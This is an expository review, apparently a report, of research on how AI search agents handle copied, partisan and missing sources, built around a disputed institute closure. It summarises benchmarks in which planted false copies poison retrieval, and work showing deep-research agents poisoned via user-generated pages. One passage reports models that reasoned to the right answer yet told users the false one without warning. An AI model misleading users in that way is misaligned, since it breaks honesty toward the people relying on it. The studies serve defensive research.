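*DRNoise* adds a single false page, but the claim about the institute appears on several websites. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tests what happens when a false claim has many copies. It uses 1,114 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The models search a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, plus added paraphrased pages that give a wrong answer. The article with the right answer stays in the collection. The models can search up to four times and get three passages each time.

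Across five general models with 3 to 32 billion weights and seven agents trained specifically to search, eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that the systems had got right without them. A single copy overturned 29% to 48% in the four systems whose single-copy results are reported together. The largest model was no more resistant to eight copies than smaller ones.

Mostly, the copies worked by keeping the original out of the results. Yang, Zeng and Li followed three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that it could answer without the copies. With one copy in the collection, the three versions retrieved the original article in 53% to 72% of runs. With eight, they did so in 20% to 31%. When they missed the original, they gave the false answer in 70% to 85% of cases, compared with 25% to 34% when they found it. Having found it, they resisted eight copies about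 as well as one. (Whether a model should count copies as separate evidence at all is a question about judging sources.)

Agents also stopped searching earlier when there were copies, whether the copies were true or false. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, averaged 2.49 searches per question without copies, 1.89 with eight copies of one kind and 1.91 with eight of the other. It seems to stop once it finds a passage containing an answer, without checking whether the answer is right.

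Giving Search-R1 five results per search instead of three did not help. Doubling its search limit to eight did not help either, because it still stopped after about two searches. Three results per search may be unrealistically few, since commercial assistants usually see more, and eight copies can fill several pages when each page shows only three results.

Forcing Search-R1 to keep searching helped less than one would hope. When the researchers made it search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen, it found the original in 29.5% of runs, up from 14%. It still followed the false claim on 55.5% of the questions it could otherwise answer, down from 64.4%. Reaching the original more often is therefore not enough, and runs that found it may have done better than runs that missed it partly because their questions were easier. The extra searches can also pursue the false claim.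 Asked who wrote a song, Search-R1 read copies naming Tim Hanseroth, searched for him, learned that he was in the singer's band, and gave his name. The writer was Phil Hanseroth. In Xiao and Yu's test, a user's wrong guess led GPT-5.6 Luna to search in much the same way.

### Training a model to keep looking

Yang, Zeng and Li blame how developers train these agents. Search-R1 and similar agents learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, and the training collections contained few false copies, so taking the first answer it found was a good strategy for an agent. Search-R1 followed false claims four to five points more often than the model its developers started from.

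Earlier work fits this explanation. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) examined 28,493 search logs step by step, including logs from Search-R1. According to a summary in *DoGBench* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the logs.

As a remedy, *EchoSpec* trains smaller models to imitate 3,582 successful example searches by a larger model. The larger model produced these searches with a hint listing the articles that led to the answer, and the researchers removed the hint before training the smaller models. Without the hint, the larger model had followed the false claim 63% of the time when there were eight copies.

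In the second stage, the smaller models trained on collections with different mixtures of true copies, false copies and altered originals. The true and false copies had the same wording except for the answer, so a model couldn't learn to tell them apart by style. A right answer earned 1 point if the model had retrieved the original and 0.25 if it had not, while a wrong answer lost 0.1. Models also earned a separate bonus for finding the original and the articles leading to it, and were rewarded for declining to answer when the original was missing.

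Search-R1 and the newly trained model were both asked when the man who employed William Flannery as an architect entered publishing. The answer is 1887, but eight copies gave 1890. Search-R1 ran one search, found three of the copies and answered 1890. The newly trained model ran a similar search but also found an article on Flannery, which named William Randolph Hearst. It then searched for Hearst twice and found the article with the right date.

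| Model | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 8 copies | Original found, 8 copies | Accuracy, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 46.0% | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with *EchoSpec* training | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 70.0% | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with *EchoSpec* training | 11.1% | 30.6% | 26.5% | 17.2% |

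The training cut deference by at least half, and both stages mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed eight copies 47% of the time after only the first stage and 69% of the time after only the second. The improvement also held with two search engines not used in training.

The trained models still missed the original about three times in four and answered about five questions in six wrongly or not at all. They were also better at resisting copies like those in their training. Qwen2.5-7B's deference was 19% when the copies came from the model that had written the training copies, and 39% when they came from a different model.

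*EchoSpec* trains only small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and every question it uses has an answer in a known Wikipedia article. The second condition is the bigger obstacle for disputed histories, because someone has to label the original source for thousands of training questions, and nobody could do that for an institute whose minutes are missing. A model might still learn a general habit of following names and dates back to earlier pages, but the paper does not test this outside Wikipedia.

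### When bad results make a search longer

Not all bad evidence ends a search early. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one new page for every query. They could make the pages look untrustworthy, make them irrelevant, or fill them with false facts. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions in seven conditions, for 33,600 runs. Half the systems were GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and the other half were small open-weight agents.

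The GPT-5 systems often responded to bad pages by searching more or declining to answer. When every page looked like clickbait from an unreliable site, GPT-5 mini at high effort reached its limit of 100 searches in 63% of runs, up from 32%. GPT-5 systems also named specific sources in their queries more often, apparently to find something more credible. Search-R1 barely reacted, and its accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. The pages contained true facts despite their style, so Search-R1 was not wrong to use them, but it showed no sign of taking the style into account.

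Relevant pages with false facts were more harmful than irrelevant pages because they gave the model an answer to settle on. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 34% of runs when all the pages were irrelevant and 59% when they were all false. SpiqaDR, a smaller agent, declined to answer 38% of the time with irrelevant pages and 15% with false ones.

Some systems answered correctly by ignoring the false pages. GPT-5 mini at medium effort still got 60% of one set of questions right when every page was false, because it had learned the answers in training. Its accuracy dropped almost to zero on harder questions whose answers it could not have learned that way, and a question about an obscure institute would presumably be like those. The main limit on these results is that no search returned more than one page, so Rousseau and colleagues could not test whether a true page beside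 a false one would have made a difference.

Long searches are common and often useless when no answer has been planted. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on 830 difficult questions with known source documents. The best model, GLM 5.1, got 74% right with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b got 38% right with a median of 33. Models that failed kept searching long after they had stopped finding anything new. For five of the six models, more than half of the errors occurred because the model never found a document sufficient to answer the question.

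The assistants in *DRNoise* and *EchoSpec* stopped with plenty of searches left, and those that Liu and colleagues tested gained little from using theirs. These results suggest that assistants need a reason to look for a particular record, such as the page a claim came from, more than they need extra searches. They also need to keep looking until they find the record or have good grounds to think it isn't there.

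### Do newer models have the same problem?

*DRNoise* and *EchoSpec* did not test the newest models, and evidence on stronger ones is mixed. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in search results with a plausible wrong one. Fourteen mostly smaller models adopted the wrong answer 68% of the time on average. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which took a shorter version of the test, did so about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%. Some models wrote the correct answer in their reasoning and then gave the user the false one without a warning.

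Claude Sonnet 5 ignored users' wrong guesses in Xiao and Yu's test, where it could find first-hand records. In this test, the researchers had rewritten the search results, so the model had little except its memory to check the false answer against. Trusting a search over memory is often reasonable, especially for facts that change. The test therefore shows that strong models depend heavily on what a search returns, but not that they would stop searching before reaching records they could find.

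*CAVEAT* (2026) offers more direct evidence about stopping. It asked agents to find the best product in an online shop that used sponsored listings and similar tactics. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that was acceptable but not the best. This is similar to ending a historical search at the first account that fits the request, although shopping is a very different task and settling for an acceptable product is more defensible than settling for an unverified account.

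### How far these tasks resemble a real dispute

*DRNoise* needs tasks with one right answer, and it defines what that requires. The true facts an assistant has found so far refute a claim when the claim is incompatible with them, and they identify the right answer when only one answer is compatible with them all. Refuting a claim is often easier. For example, financial accounts showing that the institute had a large balance on the day it closed would refute the board's statement that the money had run out, but they would not establish that the board had forced anyone out.

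Records also have to be complete before we can conclude that something they don't mention didn't happen. In the supplier task, three punctual shipments don't rule out a late one if there could have been a fourth. Likewise, if three letters from the institute's last year survive and none mentions a complaint, the complaint may have been in a letter that someone threw away. If two answers still fit the facts at the end, no method that relies only on those facts can be sure to pick the right one, because the evidence would be the same whichever answer was true.

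The institute seems to be in that position. Both accounts of its closure fit everything that survives online, and both may be partly true. Its sources therefore don't meet the entry conditions for *DRNoise*, so the 66-point drop in accuracy is not an error rate for questions like this one. An assistant that stops at the wiki article could still give a true answer, but it would do so without learning that the only witness was an anonymous employee and that the board had said something else.

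The real case may be easier than *DRNoise* in one respect. *DRNoise* scatters the truth across records and puts the falsehood on one page, but in a real dispute each side usually has a page that states its case plainly. GPT-5.4 did much better when a true report competed with the false one, so an assistant that finds both the notice and the post may well report the conflict. The real case is harder in other respects. The copies outnumber the notice, the decisive records may not be online, and a true page can also mislead. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, found that true pages answering a slightly different question lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3. A true page about why the institute lost a grant in 2007 might have this effect on a question about 2009.

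*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured early stopping and selective reading without assuming a single right answer, which suits a disputed history. It used 200 medical questions from published reviews, each with a fixed pool of studies that the reviewers had collected. The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1, according to which side it supported and how strongly, and compared the average for the studies an agent read with the average for the whole pool. With two open-weight models and four rounds of searching, the two averages differed by 0.17 on average, and changing which side's studies came first moved the agent's average by 0.24. However, the method gives every document equal weight unless the researchers decide otherwise. In the institute's case, an assistant that read five copies of the wiki article and never found the notice would look quite representative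 of what is online.

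## How assistants judge copied, partisan and informal sources

An assistant that has read five copies of the wiki article still has only one source. To recognise this, it has to trace the copies back to the employee's post, and its answer then has to reflect what it found. Models differ a great deal in both respects, and some can trace a claim well but still write as if they hadn't.

### What six copies are worth

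Suppose an assistant has found six pages which state that the board forced the director out: the employee's post, the wiki article and four copies of it. Call the claim F, and assume that someone who looked into the matter would be twice as likely to report F if it were true as if it were false. If the odds start even and n people each looked into it separately, Bayes' rule gives

P(F | n reports) / P(not F | n reports) = 2ⁿ

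Six such reports make the odds 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

The copies add no evidence that the post is true. Once it was online, the wiki's editor could copy it just as easily whether it was true or false, and so could everyone who copied the wiki. Each of the five copies therefore multiplies the odds by 1. The six pages leave the odds at 2 × 1⁵, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

The mistake gets worse when there is evidence on the other side. If the board's notice is as strong as the employee's post, it halves the odds, and the two cancel out at 1 to 1. An assistant that counted pages would instead get 64 × ½, or 32 to 1 in the employee's favour.

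A copy can add a little evidence if the copier checks the claim first. An editor who would copy 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.125, and five such editors would raise odds of 2 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1. Nothing suggests that the wiki's editor checked anything, though. Differently worded sources can also share an origin. Two former employees who heard the same rumour could each write an original post, and the two posts would provide little more evidence than one.

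### Can models tell copies from witnesses?

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models notice when sources openly copy one another. They used 100 claims about fictional things, such as the founding year of a town that doesn't exist, so that no model could know the answer. Each claim came with five web pages in shuffled order, and each page listed which of the others it cited. All five led back to one weak origin: an anonymous forum guess, a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit, a content-farm article, or a piece of fiction mistaken for fact. In some cases the pages formed a single chain, in others they all cited the origin directly, and in the rest two chains looked separate but met at the same origin.

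Ninety-six of the claims also had a control version, in which at least two independent primary records supported the claim. The models did no searching; they read the five pages, answered the question and stated how well established the answer was. A model failed if it presented a weakly supported claim as established fact, which Jiao and colleagues call citation laundering. The test measures how strongly a model asserts a claim, and a weakly supported claim could still be true.

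Seven of the twelve models presented the weak claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in 0% to 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so their low rates were not just the result of general caution. When one of the pages carried an editor's note that the claim came from a single unsupported source, no model presented it as established in more than 4% of cases, so all twelve were able to act on a warning that someone else had written.

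A low failure rate doesn't prove that a model followed the citations, because the origin pages often sounded weak, as forum guesses usually do. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran another test with 100 pairs of page sets, with every page written as a dated registry entry in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed in only two citations, so that the pages in one set all led back to a single origin and those in the other led back to two independent origins.

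The table shows how often each model called the claim established, in percent.

| Model | Weak origin | Control | Links only, one origin | Links only, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
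| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers much when the links alone changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately, did too, accepting 18% of the claims with one origin and 99% with two. Haiku and Sonnet had looked nearly perfect on the weak claims, but they accepted most of the single-origin sets once the origin no longer sounded doubtful. The wording of the origin affected all twelve models. When the researchers rewrote the origin pages as personal guesses, none accepted more than 4% of the claims, even with two origins.

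The results do not explain why so few models respond to links. Inability to read them is only part of the reason. When asked, GPT-4.1 correctly named the origins in 91 of the single-origin sets and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 84, yet the links made little or no difference to how firmly either model answered. Some models may also treat one respectable-looking registry entry as enough evidence. That may be reasonable for a founding year, but it would be a serious mistake for the institute, where the answer depends on whether the employee's story has one witness or two.

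Haiku's and Sonnet's restraint can also fail when a copy drops a caveat, such as the employee's "from what I heard". In a small pilot with 30 claims, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku never presented a claim as established when every page kept its caveat. When the original was missing and only confidently worded copies remained, GPT-4o-mini presented claims as established 23 times and Haiku 5 times. Copies tend to crowd originals out of search results, so an assistant could easily see only the copies.

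Claude Opus wrote the test claims and GPT-5.5 vetted them, and both models then scored very well, which looks suspicious. Jiao and colleagues checked by having o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write new sets of claims. The ten commercial models split into the same two groups each time, but the average failure rate of the five weaker ones dropped from 67% to 31% on o3's claims and 39% on Gemini's. The grouping is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact percentages depend on which model writes the claims.

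### Knowing where a claim came from and using it

The models that failed usually gave a reason. In 79% of the wrong answers from the six models with the highest failure rates, the model cited agreement among several sources, which it had judged by counting pages.

A full map of which page cited which helped GPT-4o-mini less than one might expect. On 30 of the claims, it still presented 22 as established when given the map. A list of the origins reduced that to 6, its own written diagnosis of the sources to 4, and a plain statement of what kind of source the claim rested on to none. GPT-4.1-mini needed only an instruction to trace the claim.

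Giving a model an explicit list of who told whom can even make it worse at tracing sources. In a separate exercise, models read about a chain of people passing on news and had to label each person as an eyewitness, someone who heard it from the eyewitness, or someone who heard it later. GPT-4o labelled everyone correctly when it had to work out the chain from ordinary sentences. When it received the list, its accuracy fell to 73%, and it mislabelled 29 of 60 later reports as coming straight from the eyewitness.

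The gap between identifying where a claim came from and using that information in an answer matters most in systems where one agent reads the pages and another writes the report. Jiao and colleagues simulated this arrangement with four OpenAI models. Each model read the pages and wrote a summary, then answered from the summary alone. In other runs, the answering model also received a short verdict on where the claim came from.

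The table gives the number of weak claims out of 100.

| Model | Recognised as weak when asked | Called established, own summary only | Own summary and own verdict | Opus's summary and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised almost every weak claim when asked, but its summaries presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary nearly solved the problem. With Opus's verdicts attached instead, the four models accepted all of the controls and none of the weak claims.

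Stating the verdict in a fixed English sentence worked as well as giving it as structured data. A freely written warning worked almost as well. It stopped every weak claim, but the models then accepted only 344 of 384 controls, apparently because the writer had added extra doubts.

This method depends on a correct verdict, because the answering model accepts whatever verdict it receives. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the verdicts, it wrongly marked 41 weak claims as having independent sources. The four answering models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 resulting answers. The method therefore moves the risk of misjudging sources to the model that writes the verdict, but people can at least check that verdict.

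The original verdicts also had no option for the institute's situation, where many copies come from one real source. Jiao and colleagues have since added a count of independent sources, which models seem able to supply. When a set of copies included one primary record, thirteen models each counted correctly in 25 to 30 of 30 cases. GPT-4o-mini had trouble only when the correct count was zero, which it gave in 3 of 30 cases. It is therefore worth asking an assistant how many independent sources support a claim, at least when the pages show what they cite.

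### Real cases from Wikipedia

Jiao and colleagues also collected twenty real incidents of copied or circular claims. For ten of them, Wikipedia's revision history shows the unsourced edit where the claim first appeared, and every page that repeated it is newer than that edit. One of the ten was about the supposedly Cameroonian origin of Amelia Bedelia, a character in American children's books. In six of the ten, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its own claim.

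When shown only the pages that repeated a claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established and Opus presented 1. With a page explaining where the claim came from, the counts fell to 1 and 0. For the ten cases with a known edit, the researchers also showed the models the edit itself. Opus presented none of those claims as established, but GPT-4o-mini still presented seven, as if the unsourced edit were another source that agreed.

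This is the closest published match to the story of the forced departure, but the institute is a harder case for two reasons. Opus reached some of its cautious answers by recalling that somebody had already debunked the claim, and nobody has investigated the institute. Also, the test pages in the larger experiment all listed their sources, whereas the wiki's editor cited none, so an assistant would have to infer the copying and could get it wrong.

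The researchers also ran GPT-4o-mini and Haiku inside an open-source research agent with a simulated search engine. The agent never retrieved the claim's weak original source, although the other pages still named it in their references. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, still presented the claim as established in all 60 runs, while Haiku did so in 4.

### Repetition and persuasion

Early research on what models find convincing looked at the text of the page. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 a disputed question, for instance whether aspartame causes cancer, along with one real web paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". They counted how often the models' answers matched each paragraph's. Relevance to the question mattered far more than scientific references or a neutral tone. Adding a line at the top of a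 paragraph saying that the text was about the question made models give that paragraph's answer considerably more often.

Those models are long out of date, but the finding helps explain why an assistant could favor a wiki article that answers the question directly over a set of accounts that are only relevant to it. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and dates and showed only one paragraph per side, so they could not test whether the identity of the source or the number of pages that agreed made a difference. Later researchers studied both questions.

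In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), four models answered controversial yes-or-no questions from memory and then read up to ten documents that all took the opposite side. The models changed their answer on 63% to 68% of the questions when the documents made different arguments, and on 70% to 77% when the documents were paraphrases of a single document.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because paraphrases counted for somewhat less than new arguments. When a model did change its answer, it took an average of about 1.4 distinct documents or about 2.0 paraphrases. Still, a paraphrase should have counted for almost nothing, since it only repeats an argument. Asking a model which document influenced its answer most is not much help. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the most influential one for Llama 3.1 70B, and the model named the right document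 on only 26% of 200 questions.

A cleaner test separates the number of people making a claim from the number of times the text appears. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables of facts about a fictional person, organisation or product. The tables disagreed on one detail, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers then added source labels and measured the change,

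SP = P(A | source labels) − P(A | no labels)

where P(A) is the probability that the model picks the detail in table A.

When each source supplied one table, the models tended to choose a government agency's over a social media user's. When the same user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the user's version, a shift of about 30 percentage points on average. The shift was 34 points when two different users supplied identical tables, but only 6 when the researchers listed both users above a single table. The models were therefore responding much more to the repeated text than to the support of a second user.

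Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but often didn't restore their original preference. Retraining one small model and prompting it about credibility cut the effect by up to 79%. In all of these tests the models made forced choices without reasoning first, and a model that thinks before it answers might do better. The effect is still bad for the institute, because the copies of the wiki article are this kind of repeated text.

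### Reputation as a shortcut

Without repetition, 11 of the 13 models in that study ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Ranking institutions above individuals is sensible for most facts, but it becomes a bias when the institution is one of the parties. Schuster and colleagues themselves note that interest groups can capture institutions, and that a marginalised individual can be more credible than the institution that drowns them out. The board and the former employee are in roughly that position, and a model using the usual ranking would favour the board before assessing what either wrote.

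Familiar names similarly influence which sources models choose. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked models to choose one of three articles on each of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which article the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

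The models' preferences varied sensibly with the subject. They picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Their preferences could also be superficial. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but only 53% of the time under its social media handle. Khan and colleagues tested twelve fairly small models, and the larger ones had stronger preferences, so there is no reason to assume that the problem disappears in bigger models.

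The institute's board wrote its own notice and published it in a local newspaper, so a reporter may not have checked it. A model could attribute the board's claims to the newspaper because the notice appears at the newspaper's web address. Nobody has tested for this error directly, but it is plausible given how source labels affect models' choices.

### Reading a source without asking who made it

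A historian reads the notice as something the board produced for a purpose. There is some evidence that models skip this step. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three years of the Polish school-leaving exam in history. Every model scored at or above the 94th percentile of students. On the questions they failed, however, the models repeatedly made an error the researchers call source decontextualization, in which they reasoned from what a source stated and ignored who had written it and when.

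One question required the models to put sources in chronological order. Six of the eight failed in every run because they compared the sources' contents without considering the authors' circumstances. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 avoided the error. The evidence is thin because it rests on a few failed questions in exams that the models otherwise passed easily. But this error would do the most harm here, because an assistant that takes "the money had run out" as information about the institute's finances, rather than as the board's public explanation, has accepted one side's account.

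Institutions also disagree in ways that are easy to miss. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) compared 102 patient handbooks from 23 American transplant centres. They had a model answer 1,115 patients' questions from each relevant handbook separately, then compared the answers in pairs. In 79% of the 5.7 million pairs, at least one handbook didn't address the question. Among the rest, 75% gave compatible but different information, 13% differed in a way that would matter to a patient, and fewer than 0.1% were outright contradictions.

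When the researchers improved the system's search, it found relevant passages that an earlier version had missed, and the share of questions with at least one real difference rose by about 16 percentage points. Each answer used only one handbook, so the study doesn't show how a model would weigh two competing sources. It does suggest that an assistant looking for flat contradictions between official sources will find very few. If the institute had also published an annual report, the report would probably leave out a complaint rather than deny that it existed.

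The model that compared the answers was good at spotting omissions and clear contradictions. Of its 18 errors against human judges, 14 involved distinguishing a harmless difference in detail from a larger or smaller one. Li and colleagues were comparing clinical advice, where a waiting period of six weeks plainly differs from one of twelve. It is harder to judge whether "resigned" and "left after discussions with the board" differ in a way that matters.

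### Which sites assistants cite

How much this matters depends on how often assistants use copied and informal pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces, and collected 26,266 different pages that the assistants cited.

The 25 most cited sites received 24% of all citations, while 59% of the sites appeared only once. Of the citations to the top 25, 33% went to government sites, 15% to Wikipedia, 15% to research publishers and similar sites, and 9% to social media, including Reddit and YouTube. News outlets barely featured among them. The largest part of the government share, about 14 of the 33 percentage points, went to PubMed Central, a US government library of journal articles, which are written by researchers rather than officials.

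Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran the text of 19,154 readable pages through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which flagged about 16% of them as AI-written. The share ranged from about 7% of the pages ChatGPT cited to 28% of those Copilot cited. Most of the flagged pages came from rarely cited sites.

The figure of 16% is probably too low. The detector made no errors on 400 test texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Its verdicts on the cited pages can't be independently checked because sites rarely disclose their use of AI. An AI-written page can be accurate, but for a disputed history, the concern is that a page a model composed from other pages is likely to repeat their claims without adding independent evidence. Because a model rewords what it copies, the page may also lack the matching phrases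 that would reveal copying by a person. Such pages can also fill a data void.

The audit's questions were about well-documented public topics, so its percentages don't apply to an obscure institute. But they show that assistants routinely cite obscure sites, so the small size of the employee's forum would not stop them from citing it.

Longer reports also draw heavily on forums and wikis. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked several deep research systems 176 questions on eleven topics. Pages that anyone can contribute to made up 17% to 23% of what three open systems retrieved and 12% of what Gemini Deep Research cited. The same few pages kept turning up for differently worded questions, so a short false addition to one popular page can end up in many reports.

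Their topics were mostly practical, such as investments and restaurants, where people have a commercial motive to interfere. The motive in an old quarrel about an institute is personal, but someone who has a grudge or wants to protect a reputation can edit a wiki just as easily.

### Two bad policies for the employee's post

A developer who worries about rumour could exclude forums, wikis and anonymous posts. When Zhang and colleagues dropped user-generated pages, this blocked false additions but made the reports worse. Automatic checks for suspicious text were not reliable enough to use instead. For the institute, exclusion would leave only one of the two sources, the notice, and by the arithmetic above the odds of a forced departure would fall to 1 to 2. In practice, this seemingly neutral rule favours whichever side can publish official statements.

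Under the opposite policy, the assistant accepts every page and weighs them all equally. It then counts the wiki article and its copies as separate support, which raises the odds to 32 to 1, and it states as fact something that one anonymous person wrote two years after the event. Switching policies changes the answer from "probably not" to "almost certainly", even though the assistant has learned nothing new about the institute.

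A better policy is to include the forum post and label it. The report could state that the claim comes from one anonymous post in 2011, that the writer claimed to be a former employee but may have been repeating what others said, and that the wiki article and its copies add nothing to it. The report should also label the board's notice as an interested party's statement and the only source for the financial explanation, because labelling only the forum post would reintroduce the bias towards institutions.

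Marking a source does not authenticate it. Anyone can claim to be a former employee, and if an outsider would have written the post whether or not the story was true, its weight falls from 2 towards 1. Readers can allow for this if they are told that the claim rests on one unverified post, but not if they are told only that "several sources report" it.

The results with explicit verdicts suggest keeping the marking intact by attaching it to the claim as a fixed sentence that no later agent rewrites. Jiao and colleagues tested this with one claim at a time. A deep research report on the institute could contain dozens of claims, many based on the same two witnesses, and nobody has yet shown that the markings would stay intact in such a report.

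## What assistants do when the record is missing

The board's minutes would probably do more to settle why the institute closed than any page discussed so far, but an assistant that searches for them will find nothing. The failed search justifies saying only that it could not find any minutes, though the assistant could instead write that none exist or that no evidence supports the employee's story.

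### Four reasons for finding nothing

A search can fail for at least four reasons, and the results page looks much the same in each case.

| What happened | How it might apply to the institute | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The event left no record | The board agreed by phone to push the director out, and nobody wrote it down | A complete set of minutes that doesn't mention it |
| The record exists offline | A former treasurer has the minutes at home | A letter to former board members, or an archive's catalogue |
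| The page has vanished | The institute published its minutes on its website, which is now offline | Saved copies in a web archive |
| The query was poor | A page uses the words "chief executive", and the assistant searched for "director" | Another search with different words |

An assistant can look for saved copies and try different search terms on its own. It usually can't write to a former treasurer, but it can tell the user whom to ask.

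Sometimes the search fails. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for specifying how business agents should behave, distinguishes a lookup that worked and found nothing from one that failed, for instance because a database timed out. Its rules don't allow an agent to treat either result as a "no" by default. An assistant that gets an error message from a web archive has learned nothing about whether the archive holds the institute's website.

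Search tools make these cases harder to tell apart because they almost always return something. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out in *Search Engines Never Say No* that a tool returns its highest-ranked passages even when nothing in its index answers the question. A query for the institute's minutes might therefore return another institute's minutes, along with the wiki article.

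Search results also change over time. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million queries three times, about five months apart. On average, about 35% of the addresses Google returned for a query appeared again the next time. Most of the missing pages had probably dropped in the ranking, so a search that fails today might have succeeded a few months ago.

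### When silence counts as evidence

Historians use the term "argument from silence" for the inference that something did not happen because no record mentions it. The argument works only if somebody would probably have recorded the event and the search would probably have found the record.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this condition. Let C be the claim that somebody complained about the director, and N the fact that a search found no mention of a complaint. If there was a complaint, the assistant finds a mention only if four things are true: someone wrote it down (probability w), the record survived (k), the record is somewhere the assistant can search (o), and the search finds it (f). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If there was no complaint, assume that the search finds no mention of one. Then

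P(C | N) / P(not C | N) = (1 − w·k·o·f) × P(C) / P(not C)

Suppose that w = 0.8, k = 0.5, o = 0.05 and f = 0.7. Their product is 0.014, so the failed search multiplies the odds of a complaint by 0.986. A starting probability of 50% would drop to 49.6%. Even a perfect search engine, with f = 1, would only lower it to 49.5%.

Now suppose that a historian reads the complete minutes and finds no mention of a complaint. Then k, o and f all equal 1, the odds are multiplied by 0.2, and the probability that there was a complaint drops from 50% to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why finding nothing with a search engine is such weak evidence about a small institute, since hardly anyone puts such minutes online.

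The loss of the minutes could be evidence in some circumstances. If the institute threw out all its papers when it closed, the loss is about equally likely under either account of the closure. A surviving minute book with only the last few months torn out would be more suspicious, because a board that had forced the director out would have more reason to remove those pages. The assistant has only failed to find any minutes, which doesn't favour either side.

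Omissions from a surviving document need the same scrutiny. The board's newspaper notice doesn't mention a complaint, but a board would probably leave one out of such a notice whether or not it had received one. The omission is therefore very weak evidence about the employee's claim.

### Matching the "no" to the question

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, turn the condition into a test for language models. Let S(q) be everything the question asks about and S(E) everything the evidence covers. When the evidence doesn't mention something, "no" is a justified answer only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

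S(q) ⊆ S(E)

meaning that the evidence covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". For example, a regulator's complete register of complaints could show that nobody complained to the regulator about the director. It could not show that nobody complained to the board.

Other researchers have built similar rules into tests and checking systems. *GroundEval* (2026) asks agents, for example, whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it also looked where the report should be. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) adds that an exploratory search with no matches does not show that something is absent from unexamined material.

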